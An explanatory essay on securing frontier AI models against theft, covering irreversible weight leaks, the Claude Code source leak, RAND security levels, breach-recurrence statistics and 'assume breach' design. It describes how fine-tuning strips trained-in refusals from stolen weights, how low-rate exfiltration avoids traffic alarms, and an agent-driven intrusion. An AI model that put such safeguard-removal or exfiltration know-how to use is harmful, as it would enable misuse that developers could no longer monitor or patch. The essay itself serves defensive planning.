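# Planning Frontier AI Security Around the Irreversibility of a Leak

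## What can leak from an AI lab, and why can it not be taken back?

Frontier AI security protects the most capable AI systems, and the knowledge used to build them, from theft and unauthorised use. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A small number of companies, known as AI labs, build such models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most security work at a lab aims to keep intruders out. A smaller body of work assumes that an intruder will get in, or already has without anyone noticing, and that the lab and its government have to plan for that.

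The most valuable things an AI lab owns are information, which works as well for a thief as for the lab. A leak happens when a copy of this information escapes, and the lab cannot take that copy back.

### What a lab has to lose

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with a fixed structure filled with more or less arbitrary numbers and repeatedly adjusts them using an enormous body of data until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

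*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains that thieves would want the weights mainly because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI: the chips, the data and the training methods. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that newer models have long since exceeded. Stealing the weights would give a rival the model without having to assemble all of those ingredients again.

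Algorithmic insights are the research ideas and training methods that let a developer build a better model, or build the same one more cheaply. Some fit in a sentence, such as "For the same computing budget, train a smaller model on more text." Others take pages to describe, such as a model's architecture, which is the structure that exists before training fills in the numbers.

Labs also hold findings that would help an attacker if disclosed, and unrepaired software flaws are the clearest example. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that Anthropic had used its Mythos model to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and that Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. A list of those flaws would be very useful to an attacker before they are fixed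 and much less useful afterwards, at least against users who install updates. The owner of such a finding cannot recall it, but the software's maker can often make it obsolete with a patch, which is not possible for a finding about a dangerous laboratory technique.

### Losing control of access, of a copy, of an idea

Most people use frontier models remotely. They send text to servers that the developer controls, and the servers run the model and return an answer, so the weights never leave the servers. Someone who uses a model this way without permission has committed an access breach, which the developer can end by closing the account or blocking the connection.

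In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum got into Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced its release to a limited set of companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounted, and the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected. A developer can only cut off an intruder it knows about, and the group still had access when the story broke. But nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone copied the weights, so the group's use of Mythos depended on a connection that Anthropic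 could close.

That June, an event unrelated to theft showed how completely a developer can close such connections. The US government, worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, barred all foreign nationals from using that model and the related Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A source close to the company said it had 90 minutes to pull its newest model (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). People disagreed sharply about whether the order was wise, but the shutdown worked technically. It would not have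 stopped anyone with a stolen copy of the weights from running the model.

Once a thief runs a stolen model on their own machines, the developer can't suspend the thief's account or shut down the server. Developers monitor a hosted model by scanning questions and answers for signs of misuse, but they never receive the ones that pass through a stolen copy. They can't patch that copy either. If a developer later learns that a certain form of question draws something dangerous out of the model, it can retrain its own copy or put a filter in front of it, but it can't make the thief do the same. Ordinary software companies can repair programs on other people's computers because those people accept the updates, whereas a thief has good reason to keep the old version.

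Stolen weights do keep one protection, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests and the weights store the effect of that training. But a thief can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. The thief collects forbidden requests, pairs them with the kind of answers the developer wanted to prevent, and trains the model on those pairs until it stops refusing. This takes little compute compared with the original training because the model already has the knowledge and skill, and the thief only needs to change when it uses them.

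Sella Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's study, made this argument in August 2024 on the podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo said that monitoring no longer matters once the thief runs the model independently, and that fine-tuning can remove trained-in guardrails, so almost nothing stops the thief from abusing the model. Researchers have since worked on safeguards meant to withstand more fine-tuning, but adding them to new models does not change a copy that has already leaked.

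A thief who has the weights still needs computing capacity to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a large model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At that rate, a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, would cost about $5,000. A thief with a few rented machines would probably pay more, and newer models use more tokens on long tasks. Even so, a criminal gang could afford heavy use. A state that hoped to supply a stolen model to its whole economy would need data centres full of chips, which it could not get by copying files. The thief may also need the model's architecture, though RAND thought an attacker might infer it from how the weights are arranged.

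The thief does not get the staff who built the model or the next model they build. The stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief can improve it. Nevo granted that a newer model matters for competition between countries, but was more concerned about someone using the stolen one to do something terrible. The developer's having a newer model makes little difference to that risk.

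Ideas are harder to contain than model weights. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a security team may notice someone copying them out. An architecture, as RAND observed, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". More people also need to know the architecture, because researchers and engineers cannot improve a design they have never seen. Most people who use the weights can do so through a software interface that never lets them read the whole file, but no interface can restrict access to what researchers already know.

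Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a lab that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each employee's trustworthiness is independent of the others'. Nevo was arguing that fewer people should be able to read the weights. The same arithmetic is more discouraging for ideas, because more people need to know them and that number is harder to reduce.

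A leaked idea is less dangerous than leaked weights because the recipient still has to train a model with it. Stolen weights could help a criminal gang within days. A training method is of little direct use without the chips, data and engineers to train a frontier model, so a stolen insight mostly helps another lab, or a state with a serious AI programme of its own.

### Secrets that can be replaced

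A good deal of ordinary security relies on most secrets being replaceable. A password, a cryptographic key or a digital certificate (a file that proves a server's or a person's identity) is valuable only because some system accepts it. When one is stolen, the owner issues a new one and sets the system to reject the old one. Security staff call this rotation, and it makes the stolen copy useless.

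The Hacker News, a security news site, reported a typical case from 31 March 2026. Attackers had slipped a remote-control program into a widely used piece of networking software, and some people who installed or updated Anthropic's coding tool during a three-hour window may have picked it up. They were advised to go back to a safe version at once and "rotate all secrets". Replacing the secrets is a real remedy, although it is a nuisance and does not undo whatever the attackers read while the old keys worked.

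A lab can't revoke stolen weights or insights as it would a stolen key, because their value doesn't depend on access to anything the lab controls. Even if the lab retires a stolen model from its own service and trains a different one, the thief's copy will run as well as it did before.

### The Claude Code leak

On the same day, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, leaked, and rotating credentials could not undo it. Claude Code is ordinary software that sits between the user and the AI model, Claude, which runs on servers elsewhere. Engineers call this kind of software a harness. It gives the model its instructions, lets it use other programs and limits what it may do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak exposed the harness but no model weights.

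Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry where programmers download software. Companies that want to keep their source code private normally publish only a scrambled version, which computers can run but people can barely read. Version 2.1.88 also included a file meant for internal debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), that file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full readable source, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. In *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (2026), Gregg and Koustenis, two lawyers writing for their firm, traced the mistake to one missing line in a configuration file. Anthropic called it a packaging error and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked.

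A researcher named Chaofan Shou spotted the file and announced it on X, and within hours copies had spread across GitHub, where most programmers share code. Anthropic promptly withdrew the release, but by then GitHub users had made more than 40,000 forks (personal copies of a shared code collection, or repository), according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Hacker News later counted 82,000 forks of a single public repository that still carried the code.

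Anthropic then turned to copyright law. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright holder can require a site to take down infringing material without first going to court. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that more than 8,000 copies and adaptations had come down, which makes it sound as if the company had at least caught most of them. The account by Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, is less flattering. The request disabled about 8,100 repositories, but many of these were legitimate forks of material that Anthropic had itself made public. Within hours the company cut the request down to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the rest. (The 8,100 are repositories, in spite of the title. One notice can cover a great many: in 2025,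 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories on GitHub.)

Meanwhile, a developer, Sigrid Jin, used Codex, a coding tool from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, to rewrite the core of Claude Code overnight in another programming language, Python. The rewrite, "claw-code", drew 100,000 endorsements on GitHub in a day. Anthropic sent takedown notices for direct copies but not for claw-code, which was still online a month later. Gregg and Koustenis pointed out that takedowns also didn't remove copies in private hands or on decentralised platforms outside US jurisdiction.

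A lawsuit might have done better against the rewrite. Jin called it a "clean-room" version, which means software written by people who have never seen the original. That description is doubtful, because the process began by feeding the leaked source to an AI system. But copyright in the United States requires a human author, and Jenkins cites a report that Claude Code had written about 90% of itself, which could have weakened the claim. No court had ruled on either question when the lawyers wrote. Even if a lawsuit had succeeded completely and the files had been removed, competitors' engineers would still have remembered what they had read.

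Readers of the leaked code learned a lot about how Claude Code works. *Inside Claude Code* describes how the tool organises its memory in three tiers, compresses long conversations, and has one agent assign tasks to many others. It also describes Kairos, an unreleased feature that would keep the agent running in the background. The leak exposed a defence Anthropic had built in, which feeds false information to rivals who collect Claude Code's outputs to train their own models. That defence presumably works less well on rivals who know about it. Criminals posted fake copies of the leaked code that contained malware. Axios judged that the leak would not sink Anthropic but gave every competitor "a free engineering education". That seems about right, because outsiders had already worked out parts of the design, and the harness is of limited use without a strong model.

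The case is good evidence about published code and the ideas in it, but weaker evidence about weights. Everyone knew of this leak within hours, and the file that exposed the code was under 60 megabytes. A terabyte of weights is more than 16,000 times as large, so tens of thousands of people would not copy it in an afternoon, which is mildly reassuring. But a spy who steals weights has no reason to post them on GitHub, so the owner might not learn of the theft for a long time and would then have nobody to send a notice to. Weights have also been published outright. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had irreversibly leaked by 2024, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

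### RAND's security levels

Much of this debate uses terms from the same RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The study lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the one below, and defines a security level for each class.

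| Security level | A system that can likely stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | Skilled individual hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
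| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers (OC5) | The strongest states, using methods they reserve for a few targets |

The word "likely" in that table means that no level guarantees protection. A lab at SL3 can probably protect its weights from a criminal gang, but SL3 gives no assurance against a foreign intelligence service. A lab at SL2 has not yet dealt with the risk from its own employees, whom RAND named among the biggest risks at that level. For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks a lab would need, as a starting point for security teams rather than a standard for certification. The experts agreed much more about what the three weaker classes of attacker can do than about the two stronger ones, so the upper half of the scale is less certain.

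The scale also measures only how hard the weights are to steal. RAND acknowledged that planning to limit the harm after a theft was important, but left it out of the study.

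## How often are organisations, and AI labs, breached again?

Organisations that have had one serious intrusion often have another. Published estimates of the share that do range from about a fifth to more than three quarters, mostly because definitions of a breach differ. Some estimates include every fraudulent email that reaches an employee, while others include only breaches that a company publicly admitted. An AI lab cares most about an intruder copying a closely guarded file, and nobody has published a rate for that.

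### What Mandiant counted

The most quoted figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organisations hire to investigate intrusions. According to the trade site Converge Digest, Mandiant reported in 2013 that 38% of targets were targeted again in 2012 after they had cleaned up the original incident. The sample was Mandiant's own clients, so it covered organisations whose incidents were serious enough to call in specialists.

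Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) used a looser measure for its new figure of 56% than for the old 38%, so the increase may not mean that repeat breaches became more common. The 56% is a share of former Mandiant clients who had gone on to buy continuous monitoring from FireEye, Mandiant's parent company at the time. Mandiant counted a customer if the same attackers, or others with similar motives, had aimed at least one "significant attack" at it in the past 19 months. Significant attacks included data theft and spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive email written for a particular person. A company could therefore apparently be counted without being breached again, for example if its staff deleted the email.

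On the same pages, Mandiant reported that significant attacks affected at least 43% of all FireEye's monitored customers, whether or not they had been Mandiant clients. People who quote the 56% tend to leave out this baseline. The rate for previously breached customers was therefore perhaps a third higher than the general rate. The comparison is rough because Mandiant did not give a period for the 43%, and the general group includes the previously breached customers. Mandiant also stated that attackers had "successfully" hit 49% of customers again within a year of a significant attack, but it did not define success.

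A year later, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2019* (2019) reported 64%, up from 56%. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2020* (2020) then applied a stricter test and reported 31% for both 2019 and 2018. It counted only unauthorised activity on at least one system, within 12 months, that was serious enough to need an investigation beyond the usual checking of an alert. Mandiant has therefore published both 64% and 31% for 2018, for much the same kind of customer. The shorter window may explain some of the gap, but the narrower definition of what counts probably explains most of it.

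The 31% figure is the most useful of these numbers to a planner. It suggests that about one in three organisations that have already needed professional help will have real unauthorised activity on their systems again within a year. However, it does not measure how often theft occurs, and it comes from customers who were paying for close monitoring, which makes discovery more likely.

Security vendors' opinion surveys are worse guides. An often-quoted survey by Cymulate, which sells tools for testing a company's defences, found that 67% of the companies that reported a cyberattack reported more than one. Respondents choose whether to answer, and someone who has just had a bad year may be more willing to. Some of the reported attacks may also have failed, so even if every respondent was honest, the 67% would not measure how often intruders get back in.

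### Public records and random samples

RiskRecon's *Risk Insights from 10 Years of Breach Event Monitoring of 109,000 Companies* (2023) avoids the problem of asking victims. RiskRecon, which rates other companies' security, searched news reports, regulatory filings and the dark web for breaches at 109,000 firms between 2012 and 2021. It was already monitoring these firms because its customers had high-risk dealings with them. It found 8,892 breaches at 6,015 firms, or 5.5% of the firms it monitored. Of the firms with a breach, 78.1% reported only one, so about 22% had at least two, and 2.7% reported five or more.

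Breaches in the RiskRecon data cluster strongly, so this is less reassuring than it sounds next to Mandiant's figures. If the 8,892 breaches had fallen on the 109,000 firms at random, about 4% of the breached firms would have had more than one. The real share was over five times as high. Firm size explains some of this clustering. Firms with more than 5,000 internet-facing systems averaged 1.28 reported breaches over the decade, 64 times the average for firms with ten or fewer.

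The 22% figure is also likely an undercount. RiskRecon warned that not all companies notice or report every breach, and that reporting rules were laxer in 2012 than in 2021. A firm first breached in late 2021 also had almost no time to report a second breach.

The best sampling comes from the British government, which has no product to sell. The technical report on the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) describes random probability sampling, mostly by telephone, used to limit self-selection bias. The newest edition, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covers 2,112 businesses interviewed between August and December 2025. Of these, 43% had identified a breach or attack in the past 12 months. Of those that had, only 19% had a single one, and 29% had them at least weekly.

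That is a repeat rate of nearly 80% within a year, but it covers breaches *or attacks*, and even receiving a phishing email counts. About half of the affected businesses (51%) had experienced only phishing, and only 2% of affected businesses reported that outsiders had got into their files or networks. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0. The survey is well sampled, but it counts the wrong thing for a lab worried about its weights.

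DSIT also counted cyber crimes, a narrower category that 19% of businesses had suffered. Victims had a median of three in the year and a mean of 19. The gap implies that a few organisations suffer a very large number of crimes, which fits the clustering in RiskRecon's records. But phishing dominates this count too.

Another British study, the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), can measure recurrence because it interviews the same organisations more than once. It covers medium and large businesses and high-income charities, and excludes phishing when comparing interviews. It sorts each organisation into one of three groups: no incident, an incident without consequences, or an incident that did some harm. At the second interview, 54% were in the same group as at the first. If the three groups were equally common, a third of organisations would match by chance, so past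 experience predicts later experience, though not very strongly. Nearly half of the organisations with no incident at the first interview had one by the second.

Thirty-four per cent of the organisations that had suffered a harmful incident had only a harmless one the next time. The survey's analysts suggested that these organisations had become more resilient, or that the later incident was less intrusive. Luck could also explain the improvement, because a group chosen for having had a bad year will usually have a better one next, whatever it does.

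### Why breaches cluster

Criminologists explain repeat burglary in two ways. A house may have a lasting feature that attracts burglars, such as a hidden back door, or the first burglary may make the next one easier because the burglar now knows the layout. Both happen in computer security. If lasting features matter most, a lab that has never been breached is in nearly as much danger as a similar lab that has. If the first intrusion matters most, preventing it is worth more than it seems, because doing so also makes later intrusions less likely.

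One intrusion most clearly leads to another when the victim leaves some of the intruder's access in place. Aldridge described this in a paper for the Black Hat security conference. Persistent attackers set up several routes into a network, sometimes with a separate internet address for each piece of malicious software, so that discovering one does not expose the rest. The security team removes what it found and closes the case. The attacker continues through another route until an outsider, such as the police, tells the organisation about the intrusion. The organisation then records the continuing intrusion as a second breach.

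Mandiant investigated a large Asian company that had noticed an unauthorised account on a billing database, shut down some old servers and changed passwords. Investigators then found evidence that more than one attacker had been active over several years and had probably stolen gigabytes of customer data. They could not work out how the attackers first got in, because the evidence had degraded over time.

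Newer espionage tools make breaches harder to clean up. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden means of entry) that intruders install on network equipment where ordinary security software does not run. It routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. Intruders using it have stayed for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90. A company that finds such an intruder may therefore have no record of how they got in or what they took in the first ten months.

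Most intruders do not go undetected for that long. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, puts the median dwell time (how long an intruder is present before detection) at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get hired and send their pay to the regime.

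Those numbers matter for model weights because an intruder with more time can copy them less conspicuously. Copying one terabyte in 14 days would take a steady 6.6 megabits per second. Over 122 days, it would take under 0.8 megabits per second, which is less than a typical video call uses. A lab could still catch this by watching closely enough, but it could not rely on seeing a sudden spike in traffic.

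Victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases. An outside party such as the police or a security company told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the other 14%, usually with a ransom note. A state that has copied a model has no reason to alert the victim. All these statistics leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true typical dwell time is longer than the published one by an unknown amount.

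In the 2026 data, prior compromise was the starting point of 10% of the intrusions for which Mandiant could identify one. Kutscher gives 30% for ransomware, double the 2024 share. Mandiant uses "prior compromise" for a foothold that a *separate* group had already established. One group breaks in, often with a malicious advertisement, and passes the access to another that does the main damage. The median gap between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. These cases are therefore mostly two stages of a single crime, and the percentages are little evidence of how often intruders return after a clean-up. A lab should still worry about a seemingly minor infection on an employee's laptop, because the access may be passed to a more damaging group.

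Victims also keep the weaknesses that let the first intruder in. RiskRecon found that firms with very poor security hygiene, such as badly configured internet-facing systems, had nine times the breach frequency of firms with very clean hygiene. Mandiant thought that financial firms were less likely to be breached again because they tightened their defences over time. The British panel suggests that many organisations improve their defences only after a harmful incident. Those that had suffered real harm were more likely to improve on a basic set of five technical controls by the next interview, but those with minor incidents showed no clear change. Near misses may therefore not be enough to teach a lab what it needs to know.

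A victim may also be breached again because it has something attackers still want. Mandiant observed that state-sponsored groups "frequently target the same victim again if access is lost". It also found more than one distinct attacker at 86% of the customers that had suffered more than one significant attack. In a broader set of cases, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2021* (2021) found more than one group in 29% of victims' networks in 2020, up from 15% in 2019.

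Government agencies are an older example. *Federal Government Most Prone To Repeat Breaches* (Peters, 2015) reported a count by the firm Risk Based Security in which six of the ten most-breached organisations were government bodies. The credit-data company Experian led the list with 56 incidents. Intruders got into the US Office of Personnel Management in March 2014, and the breach that came to light in 2015 exposed personal data on 21.5 million people, many of whom had gone through background checks. Jake Kouns of Risk Based Security attributed the pattern to valuable data, very large systems and unfilled security jobs.

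A frontier lab is more like these targets than like the average British business. It also replaces its most valuable model with a better one every few months, so a thief who already has an older model still has a reason to come back.

### Known incidents at AI developers

Little is publicly known about breaches at AI labs, and some of it became public late. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 but did not announce the breach publicly, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of it in July 2024, when Cade Metz reported it in *The New York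 Times*.

Anthropic is the clearest case of repeated breaches. Nolan confirms that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original source code in February 2025, in much the same way as the March 2026 leak. The earlier exposure showed how the tool worked and connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic withdrew that version and took the code down, but published the source of the same product again 13 months later. Days before the second leak, Fortune reported that nearly 3,000 of the company's files were publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of the Mythos model.

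Anthropic said that the March 2026 source-code leak was "not a security breach", which is fair if a breach requires an intruder. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards to save time. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the normal safeguards were in place and did not prevent the leak.

Two further cases became public in October 2026. In one, the security startup Cathedral claimed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the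 risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

In the other case, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October on an accusation of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, it shows a way to get information that encrypting the weights would not block, because executives discuss plans and research aloud.

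| Date | Developer | Route | What got out | Could the developer recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google | An employee, Linwei Ding, copied internal files | Trade secrets about AI chips and data centres | No |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker entered internal messaging systems | Employees' discussions of AI technology | No |
| March 2023 | Meta | Someone posted LLaMA, which Meta had shared with researchers | Model weights | No |
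| January 2024 | Mistral | An early-access customer's employee posted a model | Model weights | No |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Faulty release of Claude Code | Source code | Anthropic withdrew it, but could not recall downloaded copies |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Files left open to the public | Draft announcement of Mythos and other documents | No, the press had already reported on them |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Another faulty release of Claude Code | Source code, about 512,000 lines | No |
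| April 2026 | Anthropic | Forum members used a contractor's access and a guessed location | Unauthorised use of Mythos, with no known copy of the weights | Anthropic could cut off the access |
| October 2026 (reported) | Anthropic | Cathedral's AI agents came in through third-party software | Customer contact and account details; by Cathedral's account, also salary records and messages | Anthropic could close the route, but not take back what the agents had read |
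| October 2026 (arrest) | OpenAI | Alleged hidden recording device | Unknown | Not if a recording left the building |

Outsiders with no legitimate access broke into a company's systems in only two of these ten cases, the 2023 OpenAI hack and the Cathedral intrusion. Three were publishing mistakes. The other five involved, or allegedly involved, someone whom the developer or one of its customers had trusted with access. The mix is different at ordinary companies, where RiskRecon attributed 61% of breaches to outsiders and 21% to insiders, most of whom had made a mistake.

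Any public list of incidents will include too many publishing mistakes, which everyone can see, and too few cases of skilled spying, which goes unnoticed. The table therefore doesn't show that labs have less to fear from hackers than from their own staff. It also doesn't show that Anthropic is the least secure developer. Anthropic accounts for half the rows, but journalists follow the company closely, and it confirmed several of these incidents when they asked. A lab that says nothing could have a worse security record and still appear in the table less often.

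### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen the weights of a leading closed model, one available only through its developer's or partners' servers. The weights of LLaMA and a Mistral model did leak onto the internet, but both companies had already given copies to outsiders.

A clean record is evidence, though weaker than it looks. Suppose five labs had weights worth stealing from 2023 through 2026, which makes 20 lab-years. If each lab had a 5% chance of a theft every year, the chance of no theft would be 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a clean record would not be surprising. The yearly chance would have to be about 14% for the chance of a clean record to fall to one in twenty.

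That calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only half do, 20 lab-years without a publicly known theft are about as compatible with a 28% yearly chance of theft as they would otherwise be with 14%. A lab might not detect a theft, or might detect it and not disclose it. Espionage intrusions go undetected for a median of four months, and OpenAI kept quiet about the breach of its forum for over a year, which no one has shown broke a rule. The victim of a theft in the summer of 2026 could easily still be unaware of it.

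### From a yearly chance to a cumulative one

A risk that seems tolerable at one lab for one year adds up over several labs and years. Suppose five labs each have a 5% chance per year of having their weights stolen. The 5% is illustrative and can't be derived from the recurrence figures above, because they count suspicious logins, phishing emails and lost customer records far more often than the theft of a heavily protected file.

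If each lab has a 5% chance of a theft in any given year, and the risks are independent, then the chance of at least one theft across five labs over three years (15 lab-years) is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. This result depends heavily on the 5% guess. A yearly chance of 1% gives 14%, and 10% gives 79%.

The weakest assumption is that thefts are independent of one another. Labs rent computing capacity from the same few cloud companies, buy chips from the same makers and install much of the same software. Mandiant described a suspected Chinese espionage group that broke into an online software provider and from there into two of its customers, one of them a US government body. Cathedral's agents also came through third-party software, and the group that used Mythos without permission relied on details stolen from another company. In the first three rows of the table below, each lab's average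 risk stays at about 5%, but the risk is distributed differently. In the last row, a lab's risk is 5% until its first theft.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one theft in three years | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent labs at 5% each | 54% | Five thefts in the same year are almost impossible, at about one in a million |
| Half of each lab's risk comes through one supplier that all five share | 37% | There is a 7% chance that all five lose their weights together |
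| One weak lab at 17%, four strong ones at 2% | 55% | The weak lab alone has a 43% chance of a theft |
| Each lab at 5%, rising to 20% a year after its first theft | 54% | The chance that some lab suffers a second theft rises from 4% to 13% |

The shared supplier lowers the chance of at least one theft because thefts through it hit all five labs at once, so more years pass with none. But when the supplier does fail, none of them has an uncompromised model left. This is an extreme case, since a real supplier would rarely expose all five labs equally. If the supplier's 2.5% were added to each lab's own 5%, instead of making up half of it, the chance of at least one theft would rise to 57%.

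Clustering within one lab matters to the lab's plans for after a first theft. A lab that treats that theft as a one-off, and rebuilds on the same systems with the same access rules, could lose the successor model too. Clustering doesn't affect the 54%, because that number depends only on the first theft.

The row with one weak lab is the most useful in practice. The chance of at least one theft hardly changes, but most of it now comes from a single lab. Reducing that lab's risk to 2%, the same as the others, would cut the three-year chance from 55% to 26%. Halving the risk at the four strong labs instead would only cut it to 49%.

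## What does "assume breach" require of an AI lab?

"Assume breach" is the doctrine of designing and running computer systems as if an attacker were already inside. Government agencies and large technology companies were promoting it by the early 2010s, before AI models were worth stealing. An AI lab can use most of it, but the last step, evicting the intruder and restoring the systems, does not recover a stolen copy of a model.

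### From the NSA to NIST

In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who led the branch of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that protects national security information and networks, told a public forum that "There's no such thing as 'secure' any more," according to Fox News. It reported that the agency now assumed that enemies might have got into even its most sensitive networks. Plunkett concluded that the NSA had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", eWeek reported. Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised* reports that the agency turned to standardised systems, constant auditing and sensors.

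WikiLeaks was then publishing from a collection of some 250,000 US diplomatic cables, which Plunkett declined to discuss. Better auditing might have made the next such leak smaller, but it could not retrieve the cables. A commentator at the security firm Securosis supposed that the NSA's strategy must be "compartmentalization and recovery". An AI lab can also compartmentalise, dividing information so that no one person or system holds all of it, but recovery is much less useful to it.

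Four years later, Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) described an "Assume Breach" strategy for the company's cloud services. Microsoft now defines this as treating every application, service, identity and network, including its own internal ones, as insecure and already compromised. To test itself, the company has a red team of staff attack the live systems without warning the engineers who run them. A blue team, also staff, has to notice the attack and respond without knowing whether it is an exercise. Afterwards the two teams tell each other everything and look for gaps. Microsoft keeps customers' data out of these exercises.

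The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes much of the government's security guidance, turned the same assumption into design rules, one set of which is called zero trust. Old-fashioned office networks checked people when they connected and then let them move around freely. Rose's *Zero Trust Architecture* moved the protection from parts of the network to individual resources, such as files, services and accounts. Under NIST's definition, reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, the system judges every request separately and grants the least access needed, on a network "viewed as compromised". A computer would not get access to model weights just because it was inside a lab's network. The forum members who reached Anthropic's Mythos model had guessed its location, which should not have been enough under zero trust. But they also had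 a contractor's access, which a zero-trust system might have accepted.

NIST's other main contribution is cyber resiliency, the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks. It is the subject of *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide by Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues. NIST summarised the ways to limit damage as making it harder for intruders to move between machines, making them work harder, and giving them less time. Ron Ross, the guide's first author, compared a resilient system to a house in which a burglar who gets through the front door finds that every room has "either a vault or a safe" (Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021)).

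NIST's SP 800-172, first released in 2021, combines these ideas. The current version, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), came out in May 2026. It covers sensitive but unclassified government information that contractors hold, when the likely attacker is an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a skilled, well-funded group that keeps trying for a long time. The requirements bind a company only if a federal agency writes them into a contract or similar agreement, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*. The table below lists the three parts of the strategy, paraphrased from the draft by Ross and Pillitteri (2025). The examples for an AI lab are illustrations, since NIST did not write the document for labs.

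| Part | What it asks for | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration-resistant architecture | Give attackers few chances to get in, and few ways to stay | Nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval |
| Damage-limiting operations | Detect successful intrusions, and limit the effects of all intrusions, including undetected ones | A decoy weights file that sets off an alarm; a cap on outgoing data |
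| Cyber resiliency | Keep the organisation's work going through an attack, recover and adapt | Rebuild servers regularly from a known clean state |

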